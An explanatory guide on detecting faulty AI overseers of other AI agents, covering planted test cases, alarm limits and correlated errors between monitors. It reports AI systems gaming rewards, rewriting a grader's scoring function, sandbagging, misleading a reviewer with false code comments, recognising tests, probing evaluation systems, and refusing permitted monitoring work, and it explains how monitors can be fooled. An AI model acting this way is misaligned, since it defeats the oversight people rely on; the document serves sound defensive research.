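# How to tell when an AI supervisor of other AI systems has gone wrong

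## What an AI supervisor does and how it can fail

An AI supervisor, or overseer, is an AI system that judges, monitors or audits the work of another AI system. Developers use overseers to grade answers during training, to watch AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor) while they work, and to investigate incidents. People can be overseers too, but AI agents now produce far more than people have time to read.

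Suppose a software company has an AI agent write its code. A second AI system, the reviewer, accepts each change or flags it for a human engineer. A third, the auditor, reviews one in twenty of the accepted changes again and reports any verdict it disagrees with. The agent is an overseen system, meaning one whose outputs or actions an overseer judges. The reviewer oversees the agent, and the auditor oversees the reviewer. Each level of checking is a layer, so the company has two. Its engineers see only the flagged changes and the auditor's reports, so all other changes reach customers without a human having looked at them.

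### Three faults

A *compromised* overseer no longer serves the people who set it up, because someone or something has altered its weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), its instructions, its inputs or its aims. An observer may find that the running version differs from the one the company approved, for example in an edited instruction file or a log feed that drops certain lines. The wrong verdicts tend to cluster where the alteration is useful to somebody, and the overseer may be as accurate as ever on all other work. Altered aims are harder to spot, because the overseer may have picked them up in training, before the company approved it, in which case the running version matches the approved one.

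A *manipulated* overseer is intact, but the material it reads, or another system, leads it to a wrong verdict. The observer finds that the approved version is running but gives wrong verdicts on cases that share some feature, such as a reassuring comment in the code. Removing that feature changes the verdict. This fault is easy to confuse with a compromised input. An intruder who makes the log feed drop lines has compromised the overseer, while an agent that writes a misleading line into the log has manipulated it.

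A *degraded* overseer has become less accurate without anyone manipulating it. The usual cause is an update to the underlying model or a change in the work the overseer checks. The observer sees a decline that starts around the date of the change, covers a whole type of work and benefits nobody in particular.

Researchers who train AI systems have had names for similar problems for years. In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries out behaviour and receives a numerical reward for it. Often a second model, the reward model, learns from people's feedback and supplies that reward, so it acts as a supervisor. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, from reward gaming, where it leaves the process alone and exploits the reward model's misjudgements.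 The paper also discusses distributional shift, where a model's predictions tend to be meaningful only on inputs like those it trained on. These three problems match compromise, manipulation and degradation fairly closely, which is useful because the repairs differ. A more accurate reward model would in principle end gaming, but it may not help against tampering, where the developer has to protect the software, the hardware and the feedback instead.

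Leike and colleagues also reproduced a result from Atari games that shows how manipulation can look from outside. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its true score in the game collapsed. Anyone watching only the overseer's scores would have seen steady improvement. The agent didn't need to intend to deceive, because training reinforced whatever the reward model scored highly.

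Suppose the company's agent changes the page where customers download invoices, and leaves out the check that an invoice belongs to the customer asking for it. The change would let anyone with a login read every customer's invoices, but the reviewer accepts it.

Someone may have compromised the reviewer by editing its instructions a week earlier to put access checks out of scope. If so, the reviewer would flag the bug once the engineers restored the approved instructions. Or the agent may have manipulated the reviewer by writing a comment above the code with the false claim that another service had already made the check. In that case, the reviewer would flag the bug if the engineers deleted the comment. Finally, the reviewer may have degraded because the vendor replaced its model with a cheaper one that is worse at noticing missing code. The older model would then flag the bug without any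 change to the instructions or the comment.

In each case, the company's records show the same thing, one accepted change with no concerns raised. The reviewer may also be unchanged. No reviewer catches every bug, and this may be one of the misses the company should have expected. Reruns help to separate these explanations, but a language model can give different verdicts on the same input, so the engineers would need to repeat each rerun several times before drawing much from the results.

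### Hit rates, false alarms and base rates

Judging whether a reviewer has become worse requires looking at rates. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 changes in a month and 100 of them contain a serious bug. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Serious bug | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags the change | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Reviewer accepts the change | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
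| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The *hit rate* is the share of truly bad cases that the overseer flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of acceptable cases that it wrongly flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are truly bad, here 1%.

With a base rate this low, even a good reviewer raises mostly false alarms. Only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15%, point to a real bug. If one change in ten had a serious bug, the same reviewer, with the same two rates, would raise 900 correct flags and 450 false ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct. A drop in the share of correct flags may therefore mean that the reviewer has become worse, or only that the agent has become better. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because this reviewer is right on 94.95% of changes, while one that accepted everything would be right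 on 99%.

To fill in the table, the company needs *ground truth*, the correct verdict on each case, known independently of the overseer. In ordinary operation it sees only the row totals, 585 and 9,415. Engineers can split the top row into real bugs and false alarms by checking the flags, but nobody checks the bottom row, which contains the missed bugs.

The auditor's job is to check the accepted changes, but it samples only one in twenty. If ten of those changes contain missed bugs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 40%. If the reviewer's hit rate then falls from 90% to 50%, the number of flags drops from 585 to 545, which ordinary variation between months could easily hide, while the number of missed bugs rises from 10 to 50. The sample would then include at least one missed bug about 92% of the time, though the auditor might not recognise it.

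Real monitors have the same blind spot. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced models before their release, built a monitor to find models cheating in its evaluations. AISI revised the monitor several times to cut false alarms, then estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by running it on examples that people had identified by hand. AISI rightly treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. The estimate is also limited because the examples include only the kinds of cheating that people recognised.

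### Where the overseer sits in three training schemes

The code reviewer judges finished work. Researchers have also proposed ways to train AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to judge without help, and each puts an overseer at a different point in the process.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems by having them debate each other. Each states an answer to a question, they take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, and both train on the result. If the question is where to go on holiday, one system may answer Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need a list of every consideration, because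 each debater does best by raising the point that hurts the other most. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The overseer is the judge, but each debater also checks its opponent. Irving and colleagues wanted human judges but expected their time to be too expensive, so they suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. After training, the systems can answer without debating, but any errors the judge made during training will already have shaped how they answer.

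Recursive reward modeling builds overseers in steps. A user trains a first agent by giving feedback to a reward model, which rewards the agent. That agent helps the user evaluate a second, more capable agent, the second helps with a third, and so on. Leike and colleagues gave the example of training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so assistant agents help the user judge it by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and assessing the prose. The approach assumes that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The overseer at each step is the user together with the assistants, and the reward model passes on their judgement. The user does a smaller share of the evaluating with every step. The proposal left open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next.

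In iterated amplification, the overseer includes copies of the model it oversees. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method. A human expert splits a hard question into subquestions, passes each one to a copy of the current model and combines the answers. The expert and the copies together should do somewhat better than the model alone, so the model is trained to predict their combined answer. The improved model then supplies better copies, and the cycle repeats. To save the expert's time, another model learns to imitate the expert's choice of subquestions and final answers. Models trained this way learned five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written algorithm took the expert's place in these experiments,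 so they don't show whether people can split up real problems this way. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the expert and the copies also inspect the model whenever it changes.

All three schemes began with a human in charge and hand part of that human's judgement to a trained model, which can have any of the faults that a code reviewer can.

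### Who checks the checker

Whatever checks an overseer may fail too. The company's auditor could be compromised by the same intruder as the reviewer, accept the same false comment or run on the same downgraded model. A third layer would catch some of those failures, but it could also fail. Irving and colleagues describe a version of this regress within a single argument. An answer can have a flaw too subtle for a person to see, the criticism that points it out can have its own flaws, and so on.

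Putting a person at the top doesn't guarantee reliable supervision. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave two groups of people long answers from the model GPT-4 and let them check the answers online, one group with research guidance from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Researchers trying to end the regress, in which each overseer needs another, look for an *anchor*, a source of verdicts from outside the group of overseers.

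### Why this is a practical problem in 2026

Having one AI system watch another is now standard practice. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical set-up, in which one frontier AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text that agent produces while planning them. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents AI developers run internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. It argues that a developer should have to support several separate claims about its monitors, including that they cover every internal use, that they would detect an agent running without authorisation, and that they deserve trust themselves. Coverage is easy to forget, but even a monitor that catches every problem in the code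 it reviews will miss problems in code it never receives.

Supervised agents do sometimes misbehave. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a smaller case at UK AISI, a set-up mistake had made a cybersecurity test impossible to solve, and the model taking the test wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

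UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the *monitorability* of an AI system as the degree to which an observer can tell, from the system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability depends on the overseen system as much as on the overseer. If next year's coding agent explains its reasoning less clearly than this year's, the reviewer's hit rate can fall even though the reviewer itself hasn't changed, and this counts as degradation in the sense used above.

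The institute had already argued in May 2026 that this was likely to happen. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities, as well as a literature review and the team's own analysis. It concluded that the conditions current oversight depends on are likely to weaken unless developers intervene, and identified more than twenty ways this could happen. The most informative signal at present is the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that models write out in readable text. Future models might instead reason in internal states that no one can read. An overseer would then have to judge them by their actions alone, and the experts disagreed about whether that, together with safeguards such as blocking suspicious actions, would prevent harm. Models are also getting better at recognising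 tests and adjusting their behaviour to them, which weakens any audit that relies on tests.

Existing oversight techniques still largely worked well on AI systems as of May, according to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report. Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, thought that current methods could usually catch an AI system that deliberately did something bad, and called the overall state of oversight "Not great, not terrible". The worry was that oversight could get worse, and that some of it could disappear without anyone knowing, because developers don't routinely track many of the properties it depends on.

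The May report was mostly a forecast based on expert judgement. Since then, the institute has measured these properties in its tests of new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

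## Testing the overseer on cases with known answers

The software company can check the changes its reviewer flags, but finding the bugs it missed takes a lot of work. With 10 missed bugs among 9,415 accepted changes, engineers would have to read about 940 changes for each bug they found. Putting known bugs in front of the reviewer and counting how many it catches takes less work, because nobody has to read the accepted changes. A *planted case* is a case with a known correct verdict, mixed into the overseer's ordinary work to test it. If the company plants 100 serious bugs and the reviewer flags 90, the reviewer's hit rate on those bugs is 90%.

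Airports have tested their baggage screeners with planted cases for more than twenty years. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was fictional and records a hit or a miss. Laboratory experiments on visual search have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, so the fictional threats may also help screeners stay alert. It is harder to establish how much this improves the detection of real weapons, because screeners see so few of them. An AI overseer that starts each case afresh gets no such benefit, so planted cases only measure its performance.

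Clinical laboratories test their instruments in a similar way. Technicians run control samples, which contain a known amount of a substance such as glucose, alongside patients' samples. They plot the control results over time on a control chart, which marks the expected value and the limits around it. If a result falls outside the limits, the laboratory normally holds back patients' results until it finds the cause. Control samples work well for detecting instrument drift or a bad batch of chemicals. They can't reveal that a nurse put the wrong name on a tube, and most laboratory errors happen outside the analysis itself. Manufactured control material can also react differently from fresh blood, so an instrument may pass its controls and still give wrong results for patients. Similarly, an AI overseer can respond differently to planted cases than to real ones, so it may pass the test and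 still misjudge real cases.

### Why the number of flags is a poor guide

Suppose an overseer reads 100,000 transcripts a week, each a record of what an agent did on one task, and 1% of them contain serious misbehaviour. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the overseer wrongly flags 4,950 of the 99,000 acceptable transcripts. With a hit rate of 80%, it also flags 800 of the 1,000 bad ones, for a total of 5,750 flags. If the hit rate then falls to 40%, it flags 400 bad transcripts and the total is 5,350. The number of flags has fallen by only 7%, even though the overseer now catches half as many bad transcripts.

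The total number of flags can't show whether the overseer has got worse. A drop of 400 would be noticeable, because chance alone would typically move the total by only about 70 from week to week, but it could have other causes. A false alarm rate of 4.6% instead of 5% would remove 396 flags, and that would be an improvement. The total would also fall to 5,350 if the agent misbehaved in about 470 transcripts instead of 1,000. And if the false alarm rate rose to 5.4% while the hit rate halved, the total would barely move. Planting 100 bad transcripts would reveal the decline, because the overseer would catch about 80 of them before it and about 40 after it, however the agent behaved.

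### Building the cases

The most realistic planted cases are real failures that people have already confirmed. The company could use bugs from before it installed the reviewer. Bugs that reached customers afterwards are less suitable for estimating a hit rate, because the reviewer missed all of them.

There are rarely enough real failures to test an overseer on, as METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) illustrates. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, had begun using AI monitors to look for cheating in its own tests but lacked labelled examples to check them against. So it assembled 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. To find bad ones, it looked for suspicious scores, searched for words such as "exploit" and "hack", used AI to sort transcripts and had people review what turned up. This produced 103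 natural examples of reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by getting round the constraints of the task. METR also looked for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can, and found 32 runs in which models gave up with plenty of resources left, though giving up can have innocent causes.

The researchers therefore staged the sandbagging by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage or evade tasks without getting caught. The model's written reasoning often mentioned that the user had told it to do this, which would have made the sandbagging trivial for the monitor to detect. The researchers had a second model delete those mentions, and they put every transcript through the same editing, including the innocent ones, so that traces of editing wouldn't reveal the bad cases. They checked a hundred runs by hand and found no incorrect edits.

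Another approach is to give an agent a side task that the monitor doesn't know about. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), agents worked on a main task that would take a person between two minutes and four hours, and some also received a side task. The monitor saw only the main task's instructions and had to judge from the transcript whether to flag the run. The simplest way to test a code reviewer is to break a correct change, for instance by removing the check that an invoice belongs to the customer. An engineer should confirm that this creates a bug, since another part of the program may still block requests for another customer's invoice.

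The set also needs acceptable cases, and their labels matter just as much. METR had 1,014 innocent runs that people had reviewed and another 8,229 that it presumed innocent. An estimated 6% of the presumed group were labelled wrongly, so a perfect monitor tested on that group would appear to have a false alarm rate of about 6%. METR sensibly reported its monitors' results on the reviewed runs only.

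For some work, the correct verdict is a matter of opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using the preferences of ten researchers as the answer key. A model wrote the proposals, and four researchers scored each one. At first, a researcher's preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some of this disagreement came from simple mistakes, such as misreading a proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, after which agreement was 68% among the preferences they held with strong confidence. The final test kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77%. Discussion and filtering make an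 answer key more reliable, but they also remove the close calls, which are often where a real overseer most needs checking.

The test cases have to look like ordinary work. Planted changes should arrive through the same queue as real ones, at the same times of day, with similar lengths and the same kinds of author names. Planting too many can also reveal the test. The company's agent produces roughly 23 seriously buggy changes a week, so if the company planted 100 more, about four-fifths of the serious bugs the reviewer saw would be planted. This matters little if the reviewer sees each change in isolation, but a reviewer that keeps notes between changes might notice the pattern.

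The company can test the disguise by giving another model a mix of planted changes and real ones that engineers have checked, and asking which are planted. If the model does better than chance, some cue still distinguishes the planted changes. All the changes in this test should be acceptable, because otherwise the model could succeed by finding the bugs. The company also needs a list of the planted changes, stored where neither the agent nor the reviewer can read it, and software that removes each planted bug after the reviewer's verdict and before the change reaches a customer.

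### Recording a baseline

A baseline is the hit rate and false alarm rate of an overseer its owners currently consider acceptable. Each figure is hard to interpret without the other. Kucukkurt and Elasky, in *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench*, tested six models as monitors on 550 transcripts of attacks and 550 harmless ones. The last column of the table applies the models' rates to a workload where 1% of transcripts are bad.

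| Monitor | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 2.4% | 27% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 92.5% | 31.5% | 3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 86.0% | 20.4% | 4% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 61.1% | 11.8% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48.5% | 3.1% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 14.7% | 7.6% | 2% |

GPT 5.6 Luna has the highest hit rate of the six. But on 100,000 transcripts, it would catch only 67 more bad ones than Kimi K3. It would also raise more than 31,000 false alarms, while Kimi K3 would raise about 2,400.

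Many monitors give each transcript a suspicion score instead of a verdict, and their owners choose the score above which a transcript is flagged. A lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but raises more false alarms. To compare monitors fairly, researchers often set each one's threshold so that it flags the same share of innocent cases. With that share set at 5%, the best monitors in METR's 2025 tests caught 80% to 90% of the bad transcripts. Reading the agent's chain of thought mattered a great deal for catching sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, probably because cheating shows up in the code an agent writes, while holding back often leaves no sign in its output.

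A year later, the political scientists Hall and Thompson (2026) reran these tests as a pilot study in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*. They used two of the original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a second dataset of risky actions that agents had taken for ordinary users. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one of the easier cases, OpenAI's o3 model was asked to build a system to solve a programming problem. It found that it shared a software library with the program grading it, and it rewrote the scoring function so that every submission passed. All the monitors that reviewed this transcript classified it as reward hacking, as the human reviewers had.

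Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to do the task. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. In a live system, a refusal could be worse than a wrong verdict. If the software accepts every transcript that isn't flagged, an overseer that refuses to read transcripts has a hit rate of zero and raises no false alarms. A baseline should therefore count refusals separately, along with crashes and unreadable answers.

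Hall and Thompson concluded that the models they tested are not a feasible choice where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The first conclusion follows from their figures. An overseer with an 80% hit rate misses one bad case in five, and in the example of 100,000 transcripts people would have to read 5,750 flagged ones to find 800 bad ones. The second needs more care when misbehaviour is rare. The usual correction is

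estimated share of bad cases = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false alarm rate).

If 5.75% of transcripts are flagged, the hit rate is 80% and the false alarm rate is 5%, the estimated share of unacceptable transcripts is (5.75 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 1%, which is correct. But if the false alarm rate had been measured as 5.5% in the baseline, the estimate would be 0.3%, and at 4.5% it would be 1.7%. Measuring a 5% false alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 acceptable cases. The 1,014 reviewed innocent runs in MALT are enough to measure it to within about 1.3 points.

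The cases used to design an overseer shouldn't also be used to set its baseline. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a typical design process. The researchers had a model draft instructions for recognising each kind of misbehaviour, tried them on 100 randomly chosen runs, and rewrote them after spot-checking the cases that the grader had called severe. They also compared the results with a small set of transcripts that people had labelled, and had a second model challenge the severe flags. These steps are sensible, but checks on flagged cases mostly remove false alarms and reveal little about misses. The overseer will also tend to do better on the cases used to adjust its instructions than on new ones.

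### Setting the alarm limit

Even an overseer that is working properly won't catch the same number of planted cases every week. Suppose the company plants 100 bad cases a week and the reviewer's baseline hit rate is 90%. If the reviewer has the same chance of catching each case, independently of the others, the number of catches follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. Control charts traditionally use limits three standard deviations from the mean, which here gives a lower limit of 81. The company investigates any week in which the reviewer catches 81 or fewer.

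If the hit rate is still 90%, the chance of 81 or fewer hits in 100 cases is the sum, for *k* from 0 to 81, of C(100, *k*) × 0.9^*k* × 0.1^(100−*k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of 100. This is 0.458%. Replacing 0.9 and 0.1 with the new hit and miss rates shows how quickly the same limit reveals a decline.

| True hit rate | Chance of an alarm in any one week | Average wait for an alarm |
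|---|---|---|
| 90% (healthy) | 0.46% | 218 weeks |
| 85% | 16.3% | 6.1 weeks |
| 75% | 93.7% | 1.1 weeks |

The limit would give a false alarm about once in four years. It would almost certainly detect a fall to 75% within two weeks. A fall to 85% would be much harder to detect, with an even chance of an alarm within about four weeks and a 12% chance of none within twelve. Until the alarm, an overseer reading 1,000 bad transcripts a week would miss 50 more of them each week than before the fall.

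If the company waits until the count falls below 81, rather than acting at 81, false alarms become rarer, about one in 505 weeks, but the average wait to notice a fall to 85% grows from six weeks to more than nine. The baseline may also be inaccurate, because 90 catches in a single batch of 100 cases are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere between about 83% and 94%. If the true rate was 87% all along, a limit of 81 will trigger an alarm about once every 18 weeks even if nothing has changed. A baseline built from 1,000 cases would be accurate to within about two percentage points.

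To notice slow declines sooner without planting more cases, the company can also add up its results over longer periods. Over four weeks it plants 400 cases, of which a healthy reviewer catches 360 on average. A total of 342 or fewer, which is three standard deviations below that average, raises an alarm. If the hit rate has fallen to 85%, the four-week total has about a 63% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 51% for at least one alarm from four separate weekly checks. The total also gives fewer false alarms, with a chance of about 0.3% in each four-week period, compared with 1.8% for the weekly checks. The weekly check is still worth keeping because it reacts faster to a collapse.

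These calculations assume that the cases resemble one another no more than chance would suggest. If thirty of the hundred planted bugs are missing access checks and the reviewer stops noticing that type, thirty catches disappear together, which is easy to see. But if only two are of that type, the reviewer could miss both and the weekly total would hardly change. The company should therefore record results for each type of bug and keep the mixture constant from week to week. Rare types will need months of data. The company also needs a second chart for false alarms on planted acceptable cases, since a reviewer that flagged everything would catch all 100 bugs.

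### Testing continually and after every change

Weekly testing matters because an overseer can degrade without its owner doing anything. When the owner knows about a change in advance, they can also run the old and new versions on the same planted cases before switching, to see which bugs only one of them catches. This is worth doing because a newer model may refuse work that an older one did. In Hall and Thompson's case, Opus 4.8 read the transcripts when asked, but Opus 5, the later model, refused essentially the same request.

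The research proposals in the test by Baig and colleagues suggest that a new model needs testing even when it is more capable. They gave the 92 pairs of proposals to 19 models. The best, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the others all scored within the range that guessing could produce. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

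The test is too small to rank these models, because each score has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. If nineteen people each tossed a coin for every pair, the best score would be about 60% or higher roughly half the time. Fable 5 may have been doing more than guessing, because Baig and colleagues found that its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and by a similar amount when it scored the proposals one at a time. The results do rule out a large and dependable improvement from each generation of models to the next on this kind of judgement.

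Doing research well doesn't seem to guarantee judging it well either. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how efficiently models design experiments and draw conclusions from them, with a separate coding agent doing the implementation. Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best human expert attempt with less than half the computing power. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because they used different tasks and mostly different models. But a company that chose its reviewer because the model writes excellent code would similarly be assuming that a model good at doing the work is also good at judging it.

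Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected to how it compared models with researchers. The researchers had discussed their answers and the models had not, and the researchers' agreement exceeded chance only after discussion. One of the benchmark's creators conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their answers. Another reader pointed out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Both objections weaken the claim that people are better judges than models. They matter less for comparisons between models, because all the models took the same test.

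Changing an overseer's prompt or settings can matter as much as replacing its model. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order in which a model saw two proposals, the probability it gave that one was better moved by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were told not to focus on that. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models and not others. An overseer's old baseline therefore no longer applies once its owner rewrites a prompt, reorders the material in it or lowers the reasoning budget to save money.

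A change in workload calls for a new test with new planted cases. If the company's agent moves from web pages to payment software, a reviewer may still catch 90 out of 100 planted web bugs while missing most of the bugs in the code it now reviews.

### When the overseer recognises the test

The main weakness of planted cases is that an overseer may treat them differently from real ones. Suppose it recognises 80 of the 100 planted cases and flags all of them, but catches only half of everything else, including the other 20. It catches 90 planted cases, which matches the baseline, so the chart would stay flat for as long as this continued, even though the overseer's hit rate on real work is 50%.

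This can happen without any deception. Planted bugs may be easier to find than real ones. METR warns that its staged examples are often obvious and that agents might behave more subtly in practice. It adds that some sandbagging probably can't be detected from transcripts, and it regards strong results on its dataset as neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. Hall and Thompson's monitors caught 80% of sandbagging, but most of what they caught was of this staged kind. Self-attribution bias, a model's leniency towards work it has just done itself, also makes overseers look better on fixed test sets than they are in use.

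A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider the results together with its findings on whether the model recognises evaluations.

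Experiments on sandbagging suggest that behaviour alone may not expose a model of this kind. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not reliably tell them from the harmless ones. According to the AI Security Institute, the first team had trained its models to imitate weaker ones very closely, so their answers contained no obvious hints, and prompts designed to make them admit to sandbagging also failed. Methods that examined the models' internal workings were more promising. These models hid their ability during tests, whereas a bad overseer would show its ability during tests and withhold it afterwards, but in both cases the tester sees only the model's behaviour under test.

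Owners can make planted cases harder for the reviewer to recognise. They can have several people or teams build the cases independently, and investigate if the reviewer does much better on one team's cases than on another's of similar difficulty. They can also retire cases after a few uses, so that none ends up in a later model's training data. To check whether planted bugs are too easy or too recognisable, owners can compare the reviewer's hit rate on them with its hit rate on real bugs that people found without its help. A much higher rate on the planted bugs suggests a problem. Economists have studied how often to test a monitor that would rather not make the effort, but a testing schedule only helps if the monitor can't tell which cases are tests.

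How much the weakness matters depends on the fault. Degradation should affect planted cases as much as real ones, so it will usually show up in them if they resemble the overseer's current work. Planted cases reveal manipulation only if they contain the manipulation. A hundred planted bugs with no misleading comments don't test how the reviewer responds to such a comment. A compromised reviewer is the hardest to catch this way. If someone edits its instructions so that it ignores access checks in one file, its score stays at 90 unless a planted bug happens to be in that file. An intruder who can read the list of planted cases can make the reviewer flag all of them and accept anything else the intruder chooses, so the list needs at least as much protection as the reviewer's instructions.

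## What agreement between overseers is worth

Planted cases take work to build, and an overseer may recognise them. Another way to test an overseer, which needs no answer key, is to have a second one judge the same real cases and see where their verdicts differ. If the software company's reviewer accepts a change and its auditor flags it, one of them is wrong, and an engineer can find out which. If both accept the change, it goes to customers even if both are wrong.

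A second overseer helps only if it fails on different cases from the first. Two copies of the same reviewer would agree almost every time, so the second would catch hardly any bugs that the first missed. *False agreement* occurs when two overseers accept the same false claim or bad output.

Agreement between overseers does not verify their verdicts. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, a second model rechecked 40 of the study's verdicts and agreed with all of them. The paper rightly does not call this verification, because the two models may make the same errors. Forty cases are also too few for a study concerned with error rates of around 0.5%, since the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 7%. Ruling out a disagreement rate above 0.5% would take about 600 agreements in a row.

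### The false-agreement formula

The two overseers wrongly accept shares p1 and p2 of the bad cases. An overseer with a hit rate of 90% has an error rate of 10% on these cases. For each bad case, E1 is 1 if the first overseer accepts it and 0 if it flags it, and E2 is defined the same way for the second. Averaged over the bad cases, E1 is p1, E2 is p2, and the product E1·E2 is the false-agreement rate, FA, because the product is 1 only when both overseers accept.

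The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is FA − p1·p2. The *error correlation*, ρ, measures how far two overseers tend to be wrong on the same cases, beyond what chance would give. It is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives the formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use to analyse AI oversight:

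FA = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1))·√(p2(1−p2)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. FA can't exceed the smaller of p1 and p2, because the better overseer misses every case that both overseers miss.

Suppose the company's auditor judges every change without seeing the reviewer's verdict. The reviewer misses 10% of serious bugs and the auditor misses 5%.

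| Error correlation | False-agreement rate | Bugs both miss, out of 1,000 | Chance that the auditor misses a bug the reviewer missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 0.5% | 5 | 5% |
| 0.3 | about 2.5% | about 25 | about 25% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible) | 5% | 50 | 50% |

Ten times as many bugs reach customers in the last row as in the first, even though each overseer is just as accurate. In the last row, the auditor catches half of the bugs the reviewer missed, but the reviewer catches none of the bugs the auditor missed. The correlation can't go above 0.69 because the two error rates differ. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore more serious than it looks, since it is over 40% of the maximum for this pair.

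Switching to an auditor whose errors are less correlated with the reviewer's may help little if the new auditor misses more bugs. Suppose the company's new auditor halved the correlation to 0.15 but missed 10% of bugs instead of 5%. The false-agreement rate would be 2.35%, barely lower than before. This is one reason pairing models from different families barely reduced false agreement in the experiments by Gorbett and colleagues.

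Measuring ρ takes more cases with known answers than measuring a hit rate does. With 100 planted bugs, the company would expect zero or one joint misses (bugs that both overseers miss) if the overseers' errors were independent, and two or three if ρ were 0.3. Those results are too close to tell apart. With 1,000 planted bugs, it would be comparing about 5 joint misses with about 25. That would take ten weeks at 100 bugs a week.

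### How many judges a panel is worth

For larger panels, researchers often calculate the effective number of judges, meaning the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as the panel's. Suppose *n* judges make errors of the same typical size, and the average correlation between pairs is ρ. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* times the variance of one judge's error. For independent judges it would be 1/*n*. The panel is therefore worth

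effective number of judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Agreement between judges is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. Nine judges with identical errors are worth only one. If ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors, the number of independent judges a panel is worth approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows. With a correlation of 0.3, no panel, however large, is worth more than about 3.3 independent judges.

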